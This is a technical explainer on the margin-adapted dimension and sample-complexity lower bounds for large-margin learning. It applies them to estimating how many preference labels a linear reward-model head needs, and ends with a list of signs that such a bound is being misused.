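Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, define a dimension that takes the actual distribution of features into account. It is for linear functions w·z with a weight vector w of length at most 1. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_p be the eigenvalues of the matrix E[zzᵀ]. Each λ_i is the mean square of the features along one of their main directions, which equals the variance if the features average zero. The margin-adapted dimension at scale γ is the smallest k for which

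λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … + λ_p ≤ γ²k.

The definition counts the k strongest directions one by one and allows the rest to have only a small total variance.

For example, suppose the variances are λ_i = 1/i² and γ = 0.1. The variances after the first 9 directions add up to 0.105, which is more than 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Those after the first 10 add up to 0.095, which is less than 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, so the dimension is 10. The total variance is about 1.64, so a calculation from the average squared length alone would give 1.64/0.01 = 164.

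Sabato and colleagues linked this quantity to fat-shattering in their earlier paper. If every feature vector in a set satisfies the limit, not just the average one, linear functions γ-shatter at most 3k + 1 of them, or 31 when k = 10.

The lower bound of Sabato and colleagues concerns classification with labels of +1 and −1. A margin error is a label on whose side w·z does not exceed γ. They study methods that choose the w with the fewest margin errors on the sample. To guarantee that the share of wrong predictions is within ε of the best achievable share of margin errors, such methods need at least

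βk − C

examples, where β and C are positive constants without stated values. The theorem has two conditions:

- The features must be independent along the main directions, average zero, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of comparable variance.
- The best achievable share of margin errors plus ε must be below ½.

The matching upper bound, of order k/ε² up to logarithms, needs neither condition.

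To prove the lower bound, suppose a random sample of m examples is likely to be γ-shattered with all thresholds at zero. When it is, some vector w fits every label in the first half of the sample and gets every label in the second half wrong, while −w does the reverse. At least one of these vectors is wrong on at least half of the distribution, yet it has no margin errors on one half of the sample. A method that minimises margin errors may therefore return it after seeing only those m/2 examples.

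So the theorem shows that one learning rule can fail, not that every method must.

As a step in their published argument, Sabato and colleagues state and prove the lemma that a convex class can take the exact values r_i ± γ.

### Applying it to a reward model

A developer can calculate the margin-adapted dimension of a linear head without any labels.

1. For a large sample of comparisons, subtract the features of one response from those of the other, putting the two responses in random order so that the differences average zero.
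2. Multiply each difference by B, the maximum length of the weight vector.
3. Average the products zzᵀ over the sample and compute the eigenvalues.
4. Find the smallest k that satisfies the inequality.

The result describes how many directions of preference matter at scale γ for these comparisons. Substituting it for d in d/(4ε²) would not give a proven bound, because the theorem concerns wrong predictions rather than errors in logits. It also applies to a method that counts margin errors, while developers maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood. In addition, a language model's features are unlikely to be independent along their main directions.

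The independence condition can't simply be dropped. Sabato and colleagues construct two distributions over d features with the same matrix E[zzᵀ]. One requires on the order of d examples. In the other, half of the examples have only one nonzero feature, the one that determines the label. One such example is enough to learn the labeling rule, so five examples are enough with 95% confidence. Pairs of responses that an editor has made identical in all but one respect could similarly reduce the number of labels needed.

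Two other calculations avoid these gaps. The first checks whether a hard case exists among real comparisons. It takes m comparisons and forms the m × m matrix of inner products between their feature differences, before multiplying by B. By a result of Sabato and colleagues, the head γ-shatters all m comparisons if the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least mγ²/B². With m = 400, γ = 0.2 and B = 5, the eigenvalue must be at least 0.64. If it is, the developer can use d = 400 in the formula d/(4ε²), which gives 10,000 labels for ε = 0.1. The hard distribution then uses comparisons from the developer's own data, but only those 400.

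The second calculation gives a lower bound for the actual distribution of comparisons. It does not come from a published source, but it uses Assouad's method again. Let λ_j be the eigenvalues for the feature differences before multiplying by B. The hard case gives the weight on each of the k strongest directions a size a_j and a random sign. Reversing one sign changes a reward difference by 2a_j times the feature in that direction, so each label adds at most a_j²λ_j/2 to the divergence on average. Now choose the sizes so that a_j²λ_j = 2ε²/k. With fewer than k/(2ε²) labels, the total variation distance for every sign is below ½, and the mean squared error is above ε². Every method therefore needs at least

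n = k/(2ε²)

labels to reach a root-mean-square error of ε. The weights stay within the length limit B if the average of 1/λ_j over the k directions is at most B²/(2ε²).

For λ_j = 1/j², B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the largest possible k is 23, so the reward model needs at least 4,600 labels. Using 164 as the dimension in d/(4ε²) would give 16,400. This bound assumes fixed features, independent Bradley–Terry labels and a true weight vector that could point in any direction, but the features don't need to be independent.

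The distribution can also remove the need for labels. Suppose feature differences of length 1 are spread evenly over 4,096 directions, and S = 5. Every reward function in the class then has a root-mean-square difference of at most 5/64 ≈ 0.08 logits, so a model that predicts a tie for every pair meets a tolerance of 0.1 without any labels. The worst-case minimum of 15,625 labels applies only when the comparisons concentrate on about 625 of those directions.

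### Signs that someone is misusing a bound

- The claim gives no scale. "This reward model needs 100,000 labels" has no meaning without a tolerance in logits, a limit on the reward differences, and a statement of whether γ is the half-width or the full width. Tightening the tolerance tenfold can multiply the minimum by a thousand.
- The dimension belongs to the reward class, although the labels are comparisons. A warning sign is a shattered set made up of single responses. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt then inflates the number, possibly to infinity.
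- Someone uses ranking accuracy to confirm or refute a bound on reward error. The smallest model of Liu and colleagues scores 85.2% on RewardBench but only 34.0% on the part of RewardBench 2 that also tests the size of reward differences. That part asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model must score all the right answers above the wrong ones, with a gap larger than the spread among the right ones.
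- The number comes from an upper bound. That many labels are enough for some method, but far fewer may be enough too. For a linear head, the known upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of nearly 100,000.
- The label count mixes different things. A ranking of nine responses is not 36 independent comparisons, and 26 million filtered pairs are not 26 million human judgements.
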